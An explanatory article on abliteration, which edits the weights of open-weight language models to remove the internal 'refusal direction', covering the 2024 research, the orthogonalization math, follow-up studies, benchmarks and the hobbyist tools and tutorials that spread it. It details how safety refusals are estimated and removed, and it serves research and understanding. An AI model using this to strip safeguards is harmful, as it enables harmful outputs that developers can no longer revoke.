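# Abliteration: how editing the refusal out of open-weight models became a hobbyist practice

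## What abliteration changes in an open-weight model

Abliteration is an edit to the weights of a released language model that makes it stop refusing requests. The weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and abliteration changes some of them by direct calculation instead of retraining the model. The name joins "ablate" and "obliterate". It works on open-weight models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as models whose weights are freely available for download. The practice goes back to a 2024 finding that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in their internal activity. Young (2026) reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the edit requires only a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single GPU.

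### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. The resulting base model already has most of the finished model's knowledge, but it doesn't consistently refuse requests. It learns to do that in post-training, a second and much smaller round of training that turns it into an assistant.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a comparison of training methods, mixes 4,000 safety prompts with 16,000 ordinary ones. The share can be far smaller in a full-scale recipe. The open model family Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), and 10,957 of them came from CoCoNot, a safety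 dataset.

Preference optimization often follows. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the other. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this stage for its own models. The model can also generate the pairs itself. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), it produces three ordinary answers to each harmful prompt and, under a special instruction, one refusal. It also produces both answers and a refusal for harmless prompts, because a model that saw refusals only as the chosen answer could learn to refuse too much. Some developers also train models to reason about a written safety policy before answering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls this "deliberative alignment" and identifies it as the method behind the refusals of its two open-weight models.

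*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave unsafe answers at successive stages of training on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to decline. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.0%, preference optimization raised it, and reinforcement learning, the last stage, partly reversed that rise, leaving the finished instruction-following model at 3.9%. The stages differ in both data and method, so these figures don't show which of the two caused the rise.

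An open-weight model generates refusals with the same weights it uses to generate recipes, proofs and any other text, rather than with a separate refusal program.

### Why the developer loses control

A company that serves a model from its own computers has defenses besides training. It can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. It couldn't do that with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. Filters released with open weights don't help much either, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

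OpenAI acknowledged in its model card at release that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though it adds that many users will lack the skill or the incentive. But one person with the skill can publish the modified model for others to use, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a single modification can put a compromised model in the hands of many users.

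Deleting a model's refusals does not supply knowledge it never acquired, so whatever the developer left out is harder to restore. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues interpret the current evidence to mean that filtering out whole scientific domains can give durable protection, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, does not.

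### The residual stream and the matrices that write to it

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In gpt-oss-20b, the vector has 2,880 entries and the stack has 24 layers.

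Each layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP part (a small network that works on one token's vector at a time) processes what is there. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, if $x$ is the vector that enters a layer, then

$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}),$$

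and $x'$ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and starts over with the longer text.

The final operation in each attention or MLP part is a multiplication by a matrix of weights, whose result goes into the stream. These are the matrices that write to the residual stream, together with the embedding matrix that produced the first vector. They are what abliteration edits. Suppose someone has found a direction $r$ (a vector of length 1) that the model uses to signal refusal. Weight orthogonalization replaces each writing matrix $W$ with

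$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W.$$

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that lies along $r$. Suppose the stream has only two entries and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A matrix that used to write $(5, 0)$ was writing an amount $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$ along $r$. Subtracting $3r = (1.8, 2.4)$ leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, whose amount along $r$ is zero. Both entries changed because a direction can span several entries of the vector. The edited matrix has the same dimensions as before. If every writing matrix is edited this way, the model can no longer write the signal into the stream.

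### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and steering

A jailbreak prompt achieves a similar result without changing the model. The user rewords or disguises the request until the model answers. This works on closed models too, since the user only needs to send text, but it has to be done every time. Abliteration requires access to the weights, but afterwards the user can make the request plainly and get an answer.

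The older way to remove refusals by changing a model's weights is to fine-tune it on compliant examples. This uses the same supervised fine-tuning that teaches models to refuse, but pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. Dolphin's makers, for example, trained the open model Mixtral this way to undo its safety training. Someone has to write or collect the answers, and training adjusts the weights through repeated small corrections. Arditi and colleagues stress that their edit needs harmful requests but no harmful answers and no repeated corrections to the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals by accident.

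The distinction between abliteration and fine-tuning is less clear than it was. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, a recent variant that Young tested, uses numerical optimization to fit a change to each matrix instead of computing the change from a direction. The people who use it count it as abliteration because it needs no example answers and doesn't train the model as a whole.

Steering, the technique most similar to abliteration, leaves the stored weights alone and changes the activations, the numbers in the residual stream, while the model is running. Adding a direction to the stream can encourage a behavior, and subtracting one can suppress it. Arditi and colleagues prove that removing a direction from the stream at every layer and every token gives the same result as orthogonalizing all the writing matrices. Steering requires special software wherever the model runs, whereas the weight edit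 is saved in an ordinary model file that its maker can pass on.

### Counting refusals

Residual refusal is the share of harmful test prompts that a model still refuses after the edit. The estimation method that takes the least compute is a keyword count, which searches each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Heretic, an open-source tool that automates abliteration, looks for 33 such markers in the first 100 tokens. The other common approach uses a judge model, a separate language model that labels each response. WildGuard can mark a response as a refusal, while Llama Guard 2, which Arditi and colleagues used, sorts responses into safe and unsafe.

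The two approaches agree reasonably well on unmodified models but much less on abliterated ones. Young measured agreement between keywords and WildGuard with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.73 for the originals and 0.40 for the edited versions of his larger models. One reason is that edited models often answer and then add a disclaimer, which the keyword search counts as a refusal. Young had no human labels for these responses, so his figures can't be used to determine which measure is right.

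Neither kind of refusal count measures whether the answer is any good. Suppose someone asks a model how to open a neighbor's locked door, and it replies, "Great question! Every lock has its secrets. Study it closely, choose the right tool, and work patiently until it opens." The reply would count as a success for the edit because it contains no stock refusal phrase and doesn't decline the request, even though it doesn't explain how to open the lock.

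Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a score around this gap. Their judge model decides whether the response is a refusal (1 or 0) and grades how specific and how convincing it is, with both grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

With 0 for specificity and a generous 0.25 for conviction, the reply about the lock would get 0.125. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models to disguised harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the responses 0.48 higher on average than the raters did. Their own judge was off by about 0.01. Most of the prompts were jailbreaks, which tend to make a model's answers worse, so the error may be smaller for abliteration, but there is still some. Among the responses from Young's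 larger edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals, a second judge classed 75.1% as harmful, so about a quarter were neither refusals nor harmful help.

### Measuring damage to the rest of the model

An edit that stops refusals by wrecking the model is useless, so people who abliterate models also check how much else has changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the original and the edited model assign to the next token. With $p$ for the original and $q$ for the edited model, it is

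$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. Suppose there were only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry", and the original model began its answer to a harmless request with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the edited model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2) \approx 0.037$. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.226. Identical probabilities give zero. Young averaged the measure over 100 harmless prompts and selected only edits that stayed at or below 0.1.

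Tools such as Heretic compute divergence only for the first token of the answer, which is quick but misses a model that starts normally and goes wrong later. Across 56 modified models, Young found practically no correlation between first-token divergence and the change in capability. Divergence over whole answers correlated moderately with that change.

Capability benchmarks measure the damage directly by comparing the original and edited models' answers to the same questions. The following sets of exam questions and refusal-testing requests recur in the literature on abliteration.

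| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects; guessing scores about 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version with up to ten options per question |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems that take several steps |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception as the answer |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a required length |
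| HumanEval, MBPP | Short programming tasks, scored by running the code |
| JailbreakBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, for measuring refusal |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests, and safe ones that merely sound unsafe, for detecting needless refusals |

For scale, OpenAI reports MMLU scores of 85.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 90.0 for gpt-oss-120b, a model nearly six times as large. A drop of one or two points after an edit may be noise, since Young puts the standard error of a single benchmark score in his study at 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

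### How a modified copy reaches other people

A model hub is a website that stores model files so that others can find and download them. Hugging Face runs the largest, which has over two million models according to its *Hub documentation*. Publishing there requires a free account and a repository, which is a folder with a version history that holds the files. An abliterated model needs no special handling because it has the same matrices as the original with different numbers in them, so software that runs one generally runs the other.

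The uploader may add a model card, a page describing the model and how it was made, but Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that cards are not required. The card's metadata can also name the base model the copy derives from. Hugging Face recognizes four relations between the two: a fine-tuned version, an adapter (a small add-on to the weights), a merge of several models, and a quantized version, which stores the numbers at lower precision to save memory. None of these is specific to abliteration, so visitors have to rely on the uploader's name and description for the model.

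## The 2024 finding that refusal follows one direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Developers had trained Qwen and Yi to refuse by fine-tuning, and the other three families by preference optimization. All 13 models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old.

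### Estimating the direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They set aside 32 more of each kind to choose among candidate directions.

Chat software wraps every request in a template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. By the time a model reaches those tokens it has processed the whole request but hasn't started its answer. The researchers recorded the residual stream there, averaged it over each group of prompts, and subtracted one average from the other:

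$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The difference-in-means estimate subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the averages are $(2.3, 3.9)$ for harmful prompts and $(0.5, 1.5)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(1.8, 2.4)$, which has length 3, and dividing by that length gives the direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Details that vary from prompt to prompt tend to cancel out in the averages, while consistent differences between the groups remain. But the prompts in one group are both harmful and refused, so the subtraction can't show which of these differences it has captured.

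Each combination of layer and template token yields a candidate direction. The researchers kept the candidate whose removal reduced refusal most on the validation prompts, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it barely changed the response to harmless prompts. They excluded candidates from the last layers, where removing a direction might only stop a model from producing the word "I" that begins many refusals. The chosen direction came from about a quarter of the way through the layers in Llama 2 70B and more than three quarters of the way through in Qwen 72B.

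### Removing the direction and adding it

A direction can separate refused prompts from answered ones without having any effect on what the model does. To find out whether this one did, Arditi and colleagues intervened on it while the models were running. They removed it with an operation called directional ablation, which replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - r\,r^{\top}x.$$

The product $r^{\top}x$ is the amount of $x$ that lies along $r$. For the activation $(2, 1)$ it is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting $2r = (1.2, 1.6)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has nothing along $r$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. The researchers made this subtraction at every layer and every token while the models responded to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The models had refused nearly all of these requests without the intervention, but now they refused fewer and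 wrote responses that Llama Guard 2 classed as unsafe.

In the opposite test, the researchers added the full difference $d$ to the stream while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, only at the layer it came from. The models began to refuse these too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. On the validation prompts, responses became overwhelmingly likely to open like a refusal in Llama 3 8B, but the odds were only about even in Llama 3 70B.

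The researchers also linked the refusal direction to a kind of jailbreak that changes only the prompt, by appending a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. They studied one such string in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. It greatly reduced activation along the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length didn't. The parts of the model that normally wrote most strongly to that direction had shifted their attention from the request to the gibberish.

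Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their tests support this conclusion for the prompts they used, but don't rule out other directions with the same two properties.

### Why the weight edit has the same effect

Weight orthogonalization replaces each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W$. This has the same effect as ablating the direction during every forward pass, the computation that produces the next token, because the stream is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. Write $P = I - r\,r^{\top}$ for the operation that removes the component along $r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Removing a component from a sum gives the same result as removing it from each term:

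$$P(a + b) = Pa + Pb.$$

Each term a layer adds has the form $Wz$, where $z$ is what the layer has computed before its last multiplication. Since $P(Wz) = (PW)z$ and $PW$ is the edited matrix $W'$, ablating the output and editing the matrix produce the same vector.

The equality then holds throughout the network. With an edited embedding matrix, the first layer receives the same vector as it would under ablation, so it computes the same $z$ and passes the same stream to the second layer, and so on. This requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream, along with any constant terms that a layer adds to its output. If an editor leaves any of these unchanged, they can still write along $r$, and the edit only approximates directional ablation.

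Every output of the subtracted matrix $r\,r^{\top}W$ is a multiple of $r$. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why Arditi and colleagues call their method a rank-one edit. The edit can change many weights, but it only removes output along that one direction.

### Attack success and benchmark scores

The researchers tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and used a classifier to judge whether each attempt to get past refusal had succeeded. They ran the tests with and without each model's default system prompt, the instructions that software places before the user's request.

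| Model | Original model, success rate (%) | Edited, with system prompt (%) | Edited, without system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

A jailbreak that optimizes a separate string of text for each request succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen 7B, so a single edit to the model did about as well as 159 separate optimizations. On Llama 2 7B with its system prompt, the edit did worse, succeeding 22.6% of the time compared with 34.5% for the jailbreak.

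Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines while Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone doesn't explain the gap between the two families. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the system prompt, so the last column is the better guide to what an abliterated copy will do.

To look for damage, Arditi and colleagues gave the original and edited models the same benchmarks, including ARC, a set of school science questions. These are the changes for the largest model in each family, in percentage points:

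| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on the first three tests moved in both directions, mostly by less than a point, but TruthfulQA scores fell every time. TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so the researchers thought it reasonable that editing refusal would affect the answers. Earlier work had found the same drop in models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning, so something peculiar to the weight edit is less likely to be the cause.

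### Limits and the decision to publish

Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that a refusal direction exists, not as a careful study of how best to find it. They call their selection method heuristic and probably not optimal, and they consider each of their measures of coherence flawed. They warn that the result may not hold for larger, proprietary or future models. They also leave open what the direction means. Its name describes the effect of changing it, but the direction might represent harm, danger or something with no simple name.

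The researchers justified publishing by comparing their method, orthogonalization, with fine-tuning, which people already knew could remove refusals from open-weight models. Orthogonalization is simpler, and they estimated that jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model with it costs less than five dollars in computing. They accepted that this made removing refusals marginally easier but didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights. They also argued that the risk could become significant as models improve, and that policymakers need to know how weak the existing safeguards are.

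The comparison with fine-tuning supports the claim that the paper gave determined attackers little that was new. It is less useful for estimating how many other people would remove refusals once doing so became cheap and required no training data.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the direction means. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template that follows it.

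Ordinary prompts can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because models usually refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. Zhao and colleagues therefore used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same request resembled harmless ones that the model answered. Llama 3 8B refused 96.0% of a set of harmful instructions with the template tokens and 58.9% without them.

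The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so this experiment couldn't show that the two do different things.

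To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so judging a request harmful called for the agreeable answer. For harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

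The experiment is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the second direction represents refusal itself, since a direction that favored negative replies in general would also keep the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues interpret the second direction as a fairly superficial signal.

Removing the refusal direction probably doesn't make a model represent a dangerous request as safe. When researchers fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance, the models began to accept harmful requests, but their internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. The researchers didn't repeat this test on abliterated weights. If the same holds there, an abliterated model still represents a request as harmful when it answers.

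### The level that counts as zero

Directional ablation sets the amount along $r$ to zero, which assumes that zero is where a model stands when it isn't refusing. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that nothing justifies this assumption. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and in their account the constant is the amount along $r$ that harmless prompts normally produce. Their method removes the component and then puts that ordinary amount back:

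$$x' = x - r\,r^{\top}x + r\,r^{\top}\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

In the example with two entries, the harmless average was $(0.5, 1.5)$, which has a component of $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.5$ along $r$. Plain ablation turns the activation $(2, 1)$ into $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose component along $r$ is zero, lower than the harmless average. The affine version then adds $1.5r = (0.9, 1.2)$ to get $(1.7, 0.6)$, whose component along $r$ is 1.5, the same as the harmless average.

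Marshall and colleagues used the method to steer refusal in ten models, including Llama 3 70B. Its advantage was clearest in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made the model produce meaningless strings of characters, while the affine version produced coherent text. The 13 transformers in the original study stayed coherent under plain ablation, so the missing constant seems to have mattered less for them.

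The affine account changes where removal should stop, but it keeps the idea that one direction is enough.

### Many directions that each control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that idea. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, instead of subtracting averages. The corrections favored a vector that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, with little other change from removing it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.0 points, more than any drop in the table above, while removing the optimized direction lowered it by 4.4. The difference-in-means direction is therefore neither the only one that works nor the most precise.

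They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $N$ mutually perpendicular vectors $b_i$, leaving out the zero vector. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between two arrows at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone they found and removed them one at a time. They identified cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

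Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent mechanisms. Subtracting one from an activation initially leaves the amount along the other unchanged, but later layers compute new outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs can differ along both directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one and showed that removing either reduced the other in later layers.

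They therefore searched for directions that stay unaffected through all the layers when the others are removed. They found several, and removing any of them got past refusal much more often than removing a random direction, though each new one tended to work less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together gradually raised the success rate, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction alone. One weakness is that the researchers optimized every direction toward the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

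*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) also looked for several refusal directions at once, but with less even results. Leaving out the most important of five directions made removing refusal much less effective. When the researchers instead added the directions to Qwen 3 8B, the main one caused refusal, the second did so for some prompts but soon turned the output into garbage, and the fifth had no effect. They couldn't tell whether an error in their implementation was the cause.

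Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 and a few pairs close to perpendicular. Adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, but the choice of direction changed how it refused. One direction led to remarks about not being human, and another to short expressions of confusion.

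The similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At the strengths reported in Joad and colleagues' main comparison, most directions made the models refuse more than 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which left little room for differences. But the directions also followed much the same pattern at lower strengths. The researchers attribute this to a core set of internal features shared across the categories, along with specialized features that shape the wording.

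The differences between the directions were clearer when they were removed. On prompts pooled from all the categories, removing a direction estimated from a single category stopped between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the category and the model. Removing one direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87.1% in Qwen 7B, 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B and 69.5% in Llama 3 8B. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a general safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of other refusals in place. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing the same direction stopped at most 14.1% of refusals even though six of the 11 categories concern safety or content policy.

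### How many directions must go

The number of directions involved in refusal doesn't determine how many an editor has to remove. Suppose a model forms two perpendicular signals, $a$ and $b$, before it refuses. If it refuses only when both are strong, removing either one is enough. If either can trigger a refusal alone, both must be removed. Recording activations reveals two dimensions in each case, so distinguishing the cases requires a removal experiment.

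Wollschläger and colleagues tested their concept cones by removing one sampled direction at a time. A five-dimensional cone therefore contains many directions, and removing just one is enough to stop refusals. The mixed direction of Joad and colleagues likewise stopped most refusals across categories whose own directions differed considerably, presumably because it captured much of what they share.

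In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took this to be the number at which control levels off as directions are added. For each model, they used three mathematical methods to select sets of one, two, three and five directions, then added or removed each set. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction worked nearly as well as five. All three methods found an effective single direction in Qwen, and two of the three did in Llama, so it didn't have to be one particular direction. In Qwen, removing three or more directions began to make the responses incoherent.

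There is still some evidence for removing more than one direction. The gains in Gemma 2 2B are an example, and Young cites work by Piras and colleagues in which removing several directions outperformed the single-direction method. Young also notes that removing each additional direction takes away some of the model's capacity, and he concludes that a representation can have many dimensions without there being a need to remove many. That seems right for safety refusals in the small and medium-sized models that researchers have tested, where one well-chosen direction accounts for most of the effect and removing others sometimes stops the refusals that remain. Whether removing more is worth the added damage depends on the model, and several of the tools that hobbyists later built do remove more than one direction.

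The conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues also instructed their models to refuse all requests, even a question about the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Removing five directions didn't reliably stop these refusals. It had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Removing the directions estimated from harmful prompts also did little to stop them. An abliterated model may therefore still refuse when instructed to. This could partly explain why Llama 2's system prompt restored so many refusals in 2024. However, the two newer models kept answering harmful requests after the removal of a single direction, even when instructed to decline them.

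## The first scripts and the first abliterated models

Hobbyists were editing models before the paper on the refusal direction came out. On 27 April 2024, Arditi and colleagues previewed their result in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss work in progress. They submitted the full paper on 17 June. In the seven weeks between, people outside the research team published edited copies of Llama 3, along with a tutorial and a software library for making more edited models.

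The researchers also shared a notebook, a document that combines explanation with runnable code. Following it took no example answers and less memory than fine-tuning, because estimating the direction only involves running the model on prompts. But users still had to know how to use interpretability software, and they had to convert the result into a file that ordinary chat programs could load.

### FailSpy's models and the new word

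A developer who goes by FailSpy did that work within days. Featherless, which hosts open-weight models online, gives 7 May 2024 as the publication date of both *failspy/Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated* and *failspy/llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated*. People who wanted a Llama 3 that rarely refused could now just download one. FailSpy had already edited Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, in the same way and called the result Kappa-3.

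In his *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, FailSpy warned that the model might still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user about ethics. He hadn't tested it extensively, and he asked users to report any quirks so that everyone could learn about the side effects. He claimed that the model's tuning was otherwise the same as the original's but gave no benchmark scores to support this.

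FailSpy also coined the word "abliterated". On the card for a later model, *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5*, he explained that he chose it to distinguish these models from "uncensored" ones, which their makers had fine-tuned. One Hugging Face user who disliked the word proposed "debridement", which comes from a French word for unbridling and is the medical term for cutting away dead tissue. Maxime Labonne, who had popularized "abliterated", replied that FailSpy was fully responsible for the term.

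FailSpy's method changed quickly. The second version of the 8-billion-parameter model appeared on Cognitive Computations' account. According to its card, additional data had made the refusal direction more accurate, and the model was "MUCH better" at answering without disclaimers. Version 3, *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, followed on 20 May. Version 3.5 of the 70-billion-parameter model, dated 28 May, changed only one layer.

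The single-layer edit differs from the paper's method because all the other layers can still write along the refusal direction. It might still work if that layer contributes most of the signal, and it leaves more of the original model intact. There seems to be no independent comparison of refusal rates across FailSpy's versions, so the only evidence of improvement is the publishers' own claims.

FailSpy also released his code as a library called abliterator. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 21 May and the last recorded change to 28 May. The library stores a model's activations and calculates candidate refusal directions, so users don't have to rewrite the same code for every experiment. It had 19 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) after its first week and, according to the software directory SourcePulse, 536 by April 2026. Users still had to write some Python, and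 the library only worked with models supported by the interpretability package TransformerLens.

### Labonne's tutorial

Labonne, a machine-learning engineer who publishes teaching material on language models, made the method much easier to follow with his article *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024). He explained the refusal direction in a few paragraphs and then worked through an example with a simplified version of FailSpy's notebook. He announced the article on 4 June, and Hugging Face's page for it is dated 13 June, four days before the researchers submitted their paper.

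He shared the notebook on Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's computers through a web browser, so readers didn't need a suitable GPU of their own. He had also packaged the harmful and harmless prompts as datasets. This removed most of the preparation, but readers still had to choose a direction themselves by looking through the answers the notebook produced with different candidate directions removed.

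Labonne's check was much weaker than the original study's screening on 64 validation prompts. He chose his direction by reading the answers to four harmful requests, with a filter that hid answers containing "I cannot" or "I can't". Unlike the researchers, he didn't screen the candidates for side effects on harmless prompts, so his procedure could select a direction that stopped refusals but also did avoidable damage.

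Labonne described abliteration as a kind of fine-tuning without retraining and thought it had uses beyond refusal. His example was FailSpy's MopeyMule, a Llama 3 model edited to sound melancholic. But in a comment under Labonne's announcement, a student reported trying to remove the concept of a cat from Llama 3 8B, using 50 prompts about cats and 50 similar ones about other things, with no visible effect. Labonne replied that the method assumes a single direction and that he didn't expect "cat" to be that simple.

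### Benchmark scores before and after

Labonne used his own model, *Daredevil-8B*, as the example. He had made it by merging the weights of nine Llama 3 variants into one model, with the aim of scoring as high as possible on MMLU. He tested it before and after the edit, and its performance dropped on every benchmark he ran.

The scores below come from a test suite assembled by Nous Research, a developer of open models. AGIEval contains questions from exams written for people, GPT4All mixes common-sense and reading tests, and BIG-Bench is mostly reasoning puzzles. The first two columns of scores are from Labonne's model card for *Daredevil-8B-abliterated*. The last column is from his card for the repaired model and shows the scores after additional training.

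| Test | Original | Edited | Edited and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 |
| GPT4All | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 |
| BIG-Bench | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 |
| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 |

The average fell by 0.81 points, and TruthfulQA fell the most, as it generally did in the original study. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise alone is less likely to explain all of them, although this was one edit to one model.

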